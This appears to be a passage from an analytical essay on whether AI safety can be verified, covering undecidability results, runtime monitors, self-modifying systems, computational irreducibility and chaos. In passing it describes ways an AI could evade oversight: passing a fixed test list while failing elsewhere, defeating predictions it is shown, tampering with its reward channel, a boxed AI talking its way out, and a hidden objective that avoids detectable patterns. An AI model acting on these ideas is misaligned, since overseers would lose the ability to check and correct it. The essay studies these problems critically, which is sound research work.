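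Logic also limits what people can prove about individual programs. For any fixed, trustworthy set of axioms, there are programs that run forever but can't be proved from those axioms to do so. Otherwise, we could solve the halting problem by running any program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or we found a proof that it never would. If T is one of these programs, HaltHarm is harmless on that input, but we can't prove this from the axioms.

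Developers don't have to build such a program, and Sevilla and Burden think it takes deliberate effort to write one whose outcome is unpredictable even in principle. That seems fair for software written by hand. But engineers who train a neural network don't choose its individual steps with a proof in mind, so they may find it much harder to prove anything useful about it, even where the question is decidable.

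### Properties that depend on how a program works

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem in this debate. The theorem covers only semantic properties. Fox calls a property semantic if, whenever one program has it, so does every program that computes the same outputs from the same inputs. Speed isn't semantic, since idle loops can slow a program down without changing its outputs. Fox proves that no property requiring a program to stay within a time or memory limit is semantic either.

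He suspects that safety properties are often like this. In his example, a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. If the software deliberates too long, the bus goes over the cliff, however good its eventual answer would have been. Containment may also depend on a program's inner workings. A program could write a secret into its memory, where anyone watching could read it, then erase it and give a harmless answer.

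Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't prove containment undecidable. He proves that some properties outside the theorem's scope are undecidable too, and he expects containment to be one of them, partly because Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded human gatekeepers to release him in three of five experiments. Those experiments are evidence about whether confinement would work, but they provide little evidence about whether an algorithm could decide if a given program is contained.

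His objection has less force against the main proof, where Alfonseca and colleagues argue directly from the halting problem to harm, using HaltHarm. It has more force against their separate claim, based on Rice's theorem, that we may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

A universal safety checker is impossible even for programs that must answer within a time limit. Given any program T and input I, we can write a program that receives a message of *n* characters, runs T on I for *n* steps, causes harm if T has stopped by then, and otherwise replies "OK". This program always answers promptly, and it causes harm on some message if and only if T eventually stops on I. A checker that could decide, for every program that always answers promptly, whether it is safe on all messages would therefore solve the halting problem.

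### Safety without a perfect checker

A checker is sound if it never passes an unsafe program, and complete if it passes every safe one. Undecidability rules out a checker for all programs that always reaches a verdict and is both sound and complete. It doesn't rule out one that is sound but incomplete. The simplest example rejects everything. A better one passes a program only if it finds a proof of safety within a time limit. It could pass HaltHarm when T obviously loops forever, and it would reject any program it couldn't prove safe in time.

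A checker that never approves an unsafe system will always reject some safe ones, so the unavoidable errors that Alfonseca and colleagues describe could all be false alarms. The theorem doesn't guarantee that many safe systems will be rejected, or that anybody would want to use the ones that are.

The overseer may want to use another AI system as the checker. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers systems that people trust to be accurate and that are accurate, which roughly means they never make a false claim. It proves that if such a system is deterministic, people can sometimes determine whether a specific program halts on a specific input when the system can't. For example, someone could write a program that does the opposite of whatever the system predicts for it, and halts if the system declines to predict. Any prediction would be false, so an accurate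 system has to decline. People who trust the system can work this out and conclude that the program halts. The same limit applies to planning, because finding out whether a program halts amounts to finding a path from its starting state to a halting state. A trusted AI checker would therefore fail on some cases that people can solve, at least for programs designed to exploit this limit.

Engineers can also restrict the design in advance to avoid having to check arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose starting with a finite set of models and operations already proved to be aligned. If every permitted way of combining them preserves alignment, then all of the infinitely many systems built from them are aligned too. An expanded version appeared in a journal as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability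 of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

It is hard to find parts that stay safe when combined. Melo and colleagues can show that combined parts will still stop, since a finite stack of neural-network layers, each needing a fixed amount of arithmetic, also needs a fixed amount. Harmlessness is harder to preserve. A program that reads private files and a program that sends email may each be harmless alone, but together they can leak the files. Melo and colleagues leave the application to language models for future work. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted designs could ever be enough for a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, whereas Sevilla and Burden think such problems don't require arbitrary computation. Neither side has a proof, because computability theory doesn't determine how much generality those tasks need.

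A third option is to let the program run and block the forbidden operation when the program reaches it. Suppose a monitor watches HaltHarm and blocks every call to HarmHumans(). If T never stops, the program never reaches that call, and if T does stop, the monitor blocks it. Nobody gets hurt in either case, and nobody has to know whether T will stop. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Control has to decide before the run begins and allow every harmless run, while the monitor only has to recognize one operation when it comes up. An overseer can predict that the monitored program won't perform that operation, even though she can't predict whether the program will reach it.

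Melo and colleagues describe a similar filter for AI outputs. A judge function checks each output together with its input, and if the output fails, the filter substitutes a bland one that passes. This makes the system slower and sometimes less useful, but every output it releases passes the check.

Whether that makes people safe depends on the judge. HarmHumans() is easy to block because it is labelled as harmful. But a series of ordinary actions can also cause real harm, such as ordering chemicals, renting a laboratory and hiring a technician, and the judge may approve each of them. The judge may also be unable to tell what a plan would do, like the man with the air-conditioner blueprint. Blocking an action can itself be dangerous, as when a monitor stops an autopilot mid-landing. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

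### Finite machines and forced stops

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*M* different states. If it is deterministic, receives no new input, and is still running after 2^*M* steps, it must have been in the same state twice, so it will loop forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable by running it for that many steps.

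Checking whether a program halts can be impractical even on a computer with very little memory. In an example from Melo and colleagues, one megabit of memory, less than a typical photograph takes up, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. That number has more than 300,000 digits, while they suggest a practical limit of about 2^80. A checker that simulates the machine and counts its steps could take far too long to finish, but it needs only about twice the machine's memory, rather than the much larger computer that Melo and colleagues say is required and would itself need checking.

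Limiting the length of the run helps more. An overseer who wants to know whether a program will do something forbidden in its next million steps can run an isolated copy for a million steps, provided she has its inputs. Checking every possible input this way quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer, because an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values. A message of just 40 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 2 × 10^96. A proof can sometimes cover all possible inputs at once, but there's no guarantee that anyone will find one of manageable length.

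Melo and colleagues want designers to guarantee that AI systems stop. A language model already does a fixed amount of work for each word, but an agent that keeps calling the model in a loop may go on indefinitely. A counter could force the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Alternatively, designers could make continued operation less and less rewarding, with a utility of the form

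$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where *R(s)* is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C(t)* is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the more dependable of the two, since the penalty works only if training has produced a system that really maximizes *U*.

Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed stopping makes alignment decidable. This is true if the inputs are also limited in length, as in their neural-network example, but not in general. The program that runs T for *n* steps stops on every message, yet no algorithm can decide for every T and I whether it is safe on all of them. Even with both limits, an agent can do plenty of damage before its time is up, so a decidable system need not be an aligned one, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge.

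### Self-modification and chains of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that neither finite hardware nor supervision by other AI systems avoids the problem. The paper is a June 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

He accepts that exhaustive search can settle any question about one fixed, finite system. But he argues that a safety guarantee must hold on every finite configuration the system might come to use. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. The proof uses a sentence describing a grid of times and memory cells on which a given machine starts, follows its rules, and stops. Some finite grid fits the description if and only if the machine halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every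 such sentence, whether it fails on all finite grids.

The theorem is sound, but it covers structures of every size, without limit, while the overseer of one system needs to consider only the hardware that system could get. A single proof can also cover every size, as it does for the interpreter that can only display text, because more memory would not make it harmful.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even a single finite case can be PSPACE-hard, so all known methods take exponentially long in the worst case. He infers that no checker can be sound, complete and fast. This warning is useful for checkers meant to handle every possible specification, but he allows that many specifications are easier.

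His central result concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be the rewriting rule, so that program *x* becomes Φ(*x*). He assumes that what the new program computes depends only on what the old one computed, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. He also assumes that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and remains unsafe after the rewrite. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every *x*, whether rewriting leaves its safety status unchanged. From this he infers that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a permanent safety certificate.

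This inference fails in his own example, where a program is safe if it produces an answer for every input. The rewrite keeps the program's answer to input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input, so every safe program becomes unsafe. An overseer who knows that the current version is safe can therefore always correctly predict that the next version will be unsafe. The general question is undecidable here only because nobody can always tell whether the current version is safe, which is the problem we started with.

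Other rewriting rules do make the next version's safety undecidable. Suppose that being safe means answering input 0, and that the new program responds to input 0 as the old one responded to input 1. Knowing that the old program was safe doesn't then tell us whether the new one will be. But some rules preserve safety forever. A chess program could rewrite its library of openings every night and still choose only from a list of legal moves. What it computes would keep changing, and one proof would show that no version ever makes an illegal move. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting Φ can avoid his theorem, at the cost of some capacity for self-improvement. (Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty for a system that has to prove its own successors safe.)

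The argument about supervisors has a similar gap. He reasons that a supervisor verifying a general AI must also be a general AI that modifies itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and the one at the top is always unverified. But a supervisor doesn't have to modify itself, and it can be much simpler than the system it supervises. In proof-carrying code, which he discusses, a system must supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it. A small, fixed program can check the proof without being able to find it. The system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long or too hard to find, so this is another sound but incomplete checker.

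He also proves a simple result about testing. Suppose a verifier looks only at a system's behaviour and passes any system that behaves well on a finite list of inputs chosen in advance. Someone who knows the list can build a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. If the list grows after each rewrite, the system can change with it and pass every time. He doesn't claim this is likely to happen by accident. The result shows that a system can pass every test and still be unsafe on almost all inputs, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the code.

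Apart from the result about testing and the limits on speed, the preprint proves only that, in several settings, no universal checker exists. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) lists a third version under a new title, *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*. That title is closer to what the theorems support than "the unverifiability of AGI alignment". Gumbau Mezquita writes that his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever escapes its verifier is an empirical question.

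## Behaviour that can be learned only by running the computation

Even when a question about a program is decidable, the only known way to answer it may be to run the program. An overseer who needs the answer before the system acts would prefer a shortcut, a calculation that gives the same answer with much less work. Some programs have shortcuts, but for many others nobody has found one, and one may not exist.

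The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no way to significantly reduce the work needed to determine its behaviour. Many of the successes of physics come from systems that are reducible. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) gives the example of a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can calculate from Kepler's laws without tracking its molecules.

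### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's examples are mostly cellular automata. The simplest kind has rows of black and white cells, and the colour of each cell in a new row depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Under Rule 90, a new cell is black if exactly one of the two neighbours of the cell above it is black. Starting from a single black cell, this draws Pascal's triangle, with black for odd numbers and white for even ones, because each number in the triangle is the sum of two numbers in the row above. After *t* steps, the cell *x* places to the right of the starting point therefore has the value

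$$\binom{t}{(t+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

where 1 means black. If *t* + *x* is odd, the cell is white.

We can tell whether the binomial coefficient is odd without calculating it. If *k* is (*t* + *x*)/2, a 19th-century theorem by Édouard Lucas implies that the coefficient is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of *k* lines up with a 1 in the binary form of *t*. For *t* = 5 and *x* = 1, *k* is 3. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. The middle 1 in 011 lines up with a 0 in 101, so the coefficient is even (it is 10) and the cell is white. For a cell in row one million, this test means comparing 20 pairs of digits, whereas drawing the pattern down to that row means colouring about a trillion cells.

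Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the values of the left, middle and right cells above, the new cell is

$$p + q + r + qr \bmod 2.$$

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram attributes all of Rule 30's complexity to the small term *qr* in its formula. Without that term, the rule would be Rule 150, for which mathematicians can develop a complete algebraic theory. Rule 30 grows a single black cell into a pattern that has some regularity on the left but a centre column that looks random. The obvious way to find the *n*th cell of that column takes about *n*² updates.

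Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell takes effort at least proportional to *n*. The first billion cells don't settle into a repeating pattern, and 500,025,038 of them are black. We can therefore forecast very well how often black occurs, even without a proof. But to find the colour of a particular cell, we have to run the rule or look the cell up in a table made by running it, such as the one Wolfram has published for the first billion cells.

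He also tried statistical tests and neural networks, but neither helped to predict the column. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) looks for one kind of shortcut, a simple machine that reads the binary digits of *n* from last to first and reports the colour. For the column next to the centre in Rule 150, such a machine only has to check whether the digits end in an even or odd number of zeros. For Rule 30's centre column, it would need at least 8,191 internal states. This excludes only the simplest machines of this type, and the paper leaves the prize questions unanswered. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that the column never settles permanently on one colour, but it might still fall into a longer cycle.

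The history of π is a reason to be cautious about claiming that a computation has no shortcut. Until the 1990s, as Wolfram recounts, mathematicians assumed that computing the *n*th digit required first computing all the digits before it. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a way to compute it without the earlier digits, although the work still grows at least in proportion to *n*.

### What mathematicians have proved about shortcuts

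Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. A proof would have to show that no possible program can predict the rule's behaviour faster than running it, and almost all known results of this kind are weak. Many show only that a program needs some time to read its input.

Computational irreducibility has no settled definition. Krumm and Müller note that Wolfram gave no exact one in his book *A New Kind of Science*. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that a function *f* is irreducible if every efficient program for *f*(*n*) essentially has to compute *f*(1) through *f*(*n* − 1) first. It isn't clear how many functions meet this condition.

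However, no general method of prediction can always be faster than the programs it predicts. The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, the theorem shows that computers can solve some problems only if they are given more time. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies the argument to decisions.

Suppose every decision-maker is a numbered program that answers yes or no to any question within a time limit *T*, with silence counting as no. Suppose also that a predictor, *f*, correctly gives every program's answer to every question within *T*. We can then write a program, *g*, that takes a number *k*, uses *f* to predict how program *k* would answer when given *k*, and gives the opposite answer. Since *g* does little more than run *f*, it also finishes within *T*, so it must have a number of its own. If we give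 *g* that number, it answers the opposite of what *f* predicts, which contradicts our assumption that *f* is always right. So any predictor that is always right must sometimes take longer than *T*. Lloyd adds that a time proportional to *T*² is enough.

He concludes that anyone predicting our decisions must "on average" do at least as much computing as we do. The theorem doesn't support that, because it concerns the worst case. It guarantees that some program defeats a fast predictor, and the proof constructs one for that purpose. It doesn't show whether the average program, Rule 30 or a particular neural network can be predicted quickly.

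Among the 256 rules, Rule 110 is known to be universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. That includes computations that no fast method can predict, so physicists consider Rule 110 proven irreducible. Even so, some of its starting rows are easy to predict, such as an entirely white row, which stays white forever.

### Predicting less detail

Astronomers can ignore a planet's molecules because they only want to know about its orbit. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried the same approach on cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, assigned each block a value that kept only some of the information, and looked for a new rule that governs the blocks. If *A* is the original rule, *B* the new one and *C* the procedure that turns cells into blocks, they required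 that

$$C\left(f_A^{\,T \cdot t}\, a(0)\right) = f_B^{\,t}\, C\left(a(0)\right)$$

for every starting row *a*(0), where $f_A$ and $f_B$ each apply their rule once and *T* is the number of original steps that make up one block step. In words, running the original rule and then discarding detail gives the same result as discarding the detail first and then running the new rule. A forecast made this way is exact, although it covers less.

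Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow Rule 128, under which a black group stays black only if both its neighbours are black. We can therefore predict the groups without running every step, because a group is black after *t* block steps if and only if it and the *t* groups on each side of it were all black at the start.

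They found at least one coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was one of the 16 exceptions, and they didn't know whether they failed because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason. A coarse description isn't always simpler than the original rule. Rule 105, for example, becomes Rule 150, which is about equally complex.

The only simple description they found for Rule 110, the one they knew to be irreducible, was trivial. It counted a group of five cells as black only if their colours were white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that combination, so every group after the first row counts as white. *Prediction* (2010), a review of the limits of forecasting, describes Rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" under the right coarse description. That overstates the result, because this description leaves out almost everything about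 the pattern.

An overseer might still find such a description useful. "This combination never appears" is the same kind of statement as "the system never deletes the records", and anyone can verify it for Rule 110 in a few minutes by trying each possible row above. The target set is also a coarse description, since it sorts many outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results show that a system can be irreducible in detail while some of its coarse features are easy to predict, but they don't guarantee that safety will be one of those features.

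Designers may be able to make it more likely that the behaviour they care about is predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. Because the digits don't depend on the letters, they are predictable even though the whole system isn't. Similarly, an engineer could try to build an AI system whose access to dangerous tools doesn't depend on the result of any calculation she can't predict.

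### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there can't be a safety predictor even for one particular system, if that system is intelligent enough. By deliberation they mean the process of making up one's mind, which they describe as weighing the reasons for and against an action or belief. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
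2. If a safety predictor existed for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects whether its actions lead outside the target set.
3. Therefore, no such predictor exists.

They don't prove the first premise, but find it intuitively plausible because an agent might change its mind about any decision it expects to make once it has gone through the reasons in detail.

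The argument for the second premise has three steps. First, a safety predictor would have to cover any deliberation that makes harmful behaviour more or less likely. Second, a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself. Third, the predictor has to be simpler than the agent. The agent could therefore run the predictor on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which the first premise rules out.

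Lloyd's work provides some mathematical support for the first premise. He proves that a decision-maker that can simulate any program, including itself, can't answer every question about its own future decisions. If it has a time limit, simulating its decisions takes longer in general than making them. However, these results show only that some of its decisions are unpredictable to it, and the first premise covers all of them. Lloyd, for example, used to study the menu at one restaurant for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, before ordering the same half plate of chile rellenos as always. His wife knew what he was going to order, and he could have known too if he had paid a little attention to his habits.

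The argument needs the first premise to hold for the decisions that matter to safety, and sometimes it doesn't. A chess engine that chooses from a list of legal moves could predict, before it starts calculating, that its move will be legal. A safety predictor might give it this kind of information without cutting its deliberation short. The premise is more plausible for an agent that could do harm and must deliberate about whether to. Predicting whether it will do harm would then depend on how it weighs its reasons.

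An agent can also defeat a prediction by reading it and doing the opposite, as the program *g* does in Lloyd's proof. For example, an agent might cause harm if a predictor tells it "you are safe" and behave well if told "you are unsafe". Either prediction would then be false. But the overseer doesn't have to tell the agent the prediction, and a sound checker can reject every agent of this kind.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventing an agent from running its own safety predictor, perhaps by hiding its source code. They think this is ad hoc because nobody knows how to build a generally intelligent system that can't learn or do something so simple.

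### Predicting an agent from outside

An overseer with a faster computer can avoid the problem without limiting what the agent can learn. Krumm and Müller imagine a cook who chooses among thousands of breakfasts each morning. They assume that physics is deterministic and that scientists scan his brain and apartment the night before, then simulate them on a computer. If the computer is fast enough, the scientists learn what he will cook before he wakes up.

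Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that, in principle, an outsider with detailed knowledge of someone's brain might predict whether that person will have pasta or ratatouille for dinner. The person couldn't use the same method, because it takes far more computation than making the decision. The example weakens their claim that a predictor must be simpler than the agent. If the predictor takes longer to run than the agent takes to decide, the agent can't use it to learn its decision in advance, so the predictor is compatible with their first premise.

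They reply that a predictor more complex than the agent might itself be generally intelligent and need a predictor of its own. A simulator needn't have this problem, since a program that steps through another program's instructions can be quite simple. But the simulation contains the agent, so the overseer has to keep it isolated. She may also lose her speed advantage if the agent already runs on the most powerful computers available.

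Krumm and Müller conjecture that a universal computer that reproduces another program's outputs will, in most cases, do so by simulating that program step by step, however long it takes. They haven't been able to prove this or settle on the right formal statement. The conjecture concerns only exact outputs, so even if it is true, there could be much easier ways to tell whether a program's outputs are acceptable.

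Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the self-prediction argument applies only to predictions made with certainty, not to ones that are very likely to be right. Extending it to those would require claiming that no agent can predict its own decisions with high probability, but people do this all the time. For example, a person can be fairly confident that she won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. They conclude that the argument counts against provably safe AI but has no bearing on probabilistic predictions of safety. In a shorter follow-up, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn describes a large part of the original essay as an intuition-based argument that is "inessential to the article's main point". One commenter replied that he had given up on guarantees of safety long ago, and thought most of the field had too.

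### The good regulator theorem

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still doubt that probabilistic predictions will be good enough. With so much at stake, they want a proof that any error will stay within a fixed margin, and they know of no method that provides one. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

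On their reading, anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must be structurally isomorphic to it, meaning that the parts of one correspond exactly to the parts of the other. Anything that controlled an advanced AI would then be at least as complex as the AI, and potentially just as dangerous.

The theorem is much weaker than this. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system, and they count it as good if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. In symbols, the response *R* is a function of the state *S*:

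$$R = h(S)$$

A model here is only a function *h* that assigns a regulator's response to each state of the system. Because *h* can assign the same response to many states, the regulator can be far simpler than the system. A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, for all the possible arrangements of air molecules in a room.

Their definition of a good regulator also ignores whether the outcome is desirable. A device that burned the house down every time could meet it, because the outcome would be very consistent. Finally, the theorem is about control, while an overseer deciding whether to switch a system on may only need to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the controller of an advanced AI must be a second AI of the same kind, though control may still be difficult.

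### Chaos in the environment

An overseer with a perfect copy of an agent and unlimited computing power still can't predict the agent's actions if she doesn't know what inputs it will receive. Many of those inputs come from chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. This problem differs from the one with Rule 30, where anyone can write down the starting row exactly.

Suppose that an error of size $\delta_0$ in today's measurements grows to

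$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{t}$$

after *t* days, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds some limit $\Delta$. The forecast then lasts for $\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)$ days. If the initial error is a million times smaller than the limit, that comes to 13.8 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate add only 6.9 days. To make a forecast last 100 days, the initial error would have to be about 10⁴³ times smaller than the limit.

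The real atmosphere is more complicated than this, but there is a similar limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. Heninger and Johnson (2023) report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages for the same place.

An AI system that responds to the weather is unpredictable for the same reason. If it trades electricity from wind farms, nobody can know today what it will buy in three weeks. Its overseer may still be able to estimate from past weather how often it will buy, and if a fixed limit stops it from exceeding its budget, she can rely on that limit in any weather. *Prediction* gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air pressure reliably stays much the same. Heninger and Johnson warn,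 however, that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that is trying to control the future. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, considers a familiar story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in her next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous because the plan would depend at some point on a chaotic system that no intelligence could predict. The group compares it to pinball, where neither a person nor a machine can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before coming back.

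But a capable agent doesn't have to plan that way. When *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that expert pinball players keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Another thought that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Commenters also noted that chaotic systems can be easy to steer, because a small push can have a large effect, although the agent has to keep pushing. In the example above, an error grows about 2.7 times larger between daily corrections, but ten trillion times larger if the agent leaves the system alone for a month.

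AI Impacts thinks chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. Where the brain is chaotic, small differences between neurons typically grow in less than a second, so an AI couldn't reliably test its messages on a simulated copy of someone. Commenters were less reassured, because people already manipulate one another without simulating brains.

An AI system trying to bring about a precise outcome far in the future, through events as chaotic as the weather, would have to keep observing and intervening. That would give its overseers more chances to notice what it is doing or stop it. A plan that needs little precision, such as releasing a contagious disease, would not give them this advantage, because it could succeed without a forecast of who would catch the disease first.

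## When the objective is known but the policy it calls for cannot be computed

By running an isolated copy of a system, an overseer can sometimes find out what it will do. She may still not know what it ought to do, even if the designers have stated its objective exactly. Suppose they have written down a utility function *U*, which gives every possible outcome a score. The intended policy is then the one with the highest expected utility:

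$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid \pi\,]$$

This formula picks out a policy in the same way that "the tallest person alive" picks out a person, without telling anyone where to look. The AI system may not know the answer either. It acts on some approximation to π\*, and without π\* itself it usually can't tell how good the approximation is. (Training might also fail to give the system this objective at all, which is a separate problem.)

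### A policy no computer can follow

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that he described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), tries to collect as much reward as possible. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. In simplified form, it chooses the action

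$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V_q(a)$$

where *q* runs over all those programs and ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits. $V_q(a)$ is the total reward the agent would receive if *q* were the true description of the world, and if it took action *a* now and went on choosing in the same way afterwards. A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much.

No computer can run this procedure. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains why with an argument similar to Turing's proof about the halting problem. In any computable world, AIXI eventually learns to predict the results of its own actions perfectly. If AIXI were computable, a computable world could contain a copy of it, compute AIXI's next prediction, and do something else. AIXI would then keep predicting wrongly, which contradicts the claim that it learns to predict perfectly. A nearly optimal policy can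 also be uncomputable, because the paper constructs versions of AIXI in which such a policy solves problems as hard as the halting problem.

Hutter also proposed a bounded version, which considers only agent programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose each action. It needs about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per action. If *l* is 100, which is enough for about a dozen characters of text, $2^l$ is about 10³⁰. Even if *t* is 1, a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action.

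An engineer who built a cruder approximation of this policy might find it hard to tell when it had gone wrong. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that agents that are very good at maximising a reward they observe will probably find clever ways to seize control of the channel that delivers it. If the engineer caught her system tampering with its reward sensor, she might think it was malfunctioning, even though it was doing what the stated objective called for.

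### Chess and checkers

A program could in principle play perfect chess by listing every possible continuation to the end of the game, marking each final position as a win, loss or draw, and working backwards on the assumption that both sides always choose their best move. Soares and Fallenstein recount that in 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon described the ideal solution in 1950. Nobody can carry it out in full, but Soares and Fallenstein regard it as a great insight because it made clear what problem a practical chess program is meant to solve. An engineer also needs to understand why her particular program should solve that problem, and they think we need both kinds of understanding before we can trust a system that is smarter than we are.

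People have a policy for checkers that is perfect in the sense that it never loses from the starting position. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but their proof had to examine only about 10¹⁴ of them, because they needed just one good enough answer to each of the opponent's moves. The policy doesn't give the best move in every position that could arise.

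Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A proof that left out the same proportion of them as the checkers proof did would still have to cover about 10³⁸. At a billion billion positions a second, checking them would take more than 200 times the age of the universe. A better method might leave out far more, but nobody has found one. Complete tables exist only for endings with seven pieces or fewer.

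### Objectives that refer to idealised judgement

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very capable AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that they would want the same things. A simpler objective of the same type is to do whatever the overseer would approve of after unlimited reflection.

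Nobody can look up what either objective requires. The overseer knows what she thinks today, but she can't reflect forever, and she may not be able to predict where her deliberation would lead without going through it. The definition may not even pick out a single policy, whereas the rules of chess fix the value of every position. Someone who hears the arguments for an action first might reach a different opinion from someone who hears the arguments against it first, however long both think. The designers would have to specify the order of the arguments and many other details of the idealised process, and each choice could change the result.

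### Telling an error from an intended act

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system to minimise deaths from malaria over the next 20 years, and the system stops insecticide spraying in one district. It may have worked out that more spraying there would breed resistant mosquitoes and cause more deaths later. It may have miscalculated. Or training may have given it a slightly different objective, such as minimising reported deaths, and the clinics in that district keep such poor records that many deaths would go unreported.

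The overseer in this example knows exactly what the system did, and she may even have predicted it a month ahead. Unlike the man with the air-conditioner blueprint, who couldn't tell what the machine would do, she may also understand the consequences very well. But even if she knows that stopping the spraying will cause 200 deaths this year, she still has to know how many people would have died over 20 years under the best alternative. She could learn that only from the intended policy.

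In a chess ending with seven pieces, an observer can check an engine's moves against tables of perfect play and see at once if it has turned a won position into a draw. The observer can't tell from the tables whether the engine made a mistake or gave up the win on purpose, but can rule out a brilliant move that they were too weak to understand.

An overseer can often check a system's behaviour without working out the intended policy. If her target set only requires that no patient records leave the ministry, she can check that directly. She can also look for patterns across many decisions. Random miscalculations should not consistently favour one kind of district, whereas a system with an objective based on reported deaths should keep favouring districts with poor records. This evidence is limited, because a flaw in the system's model of malaria could also produce a pattern, and a capable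 system with a hidden objective might avoid producing an obvious one. If the objective is what she would approve of after unlimited reflection, she may be unable to score even the results.

### Checking an answer through debate

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Factoring a large number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a calculator can multiply two proposed factors. Many answers from a capable AI system won't be this easy to check, since a person may be unable to spot a subtle flaw in a plan even when she can read the whole plan.

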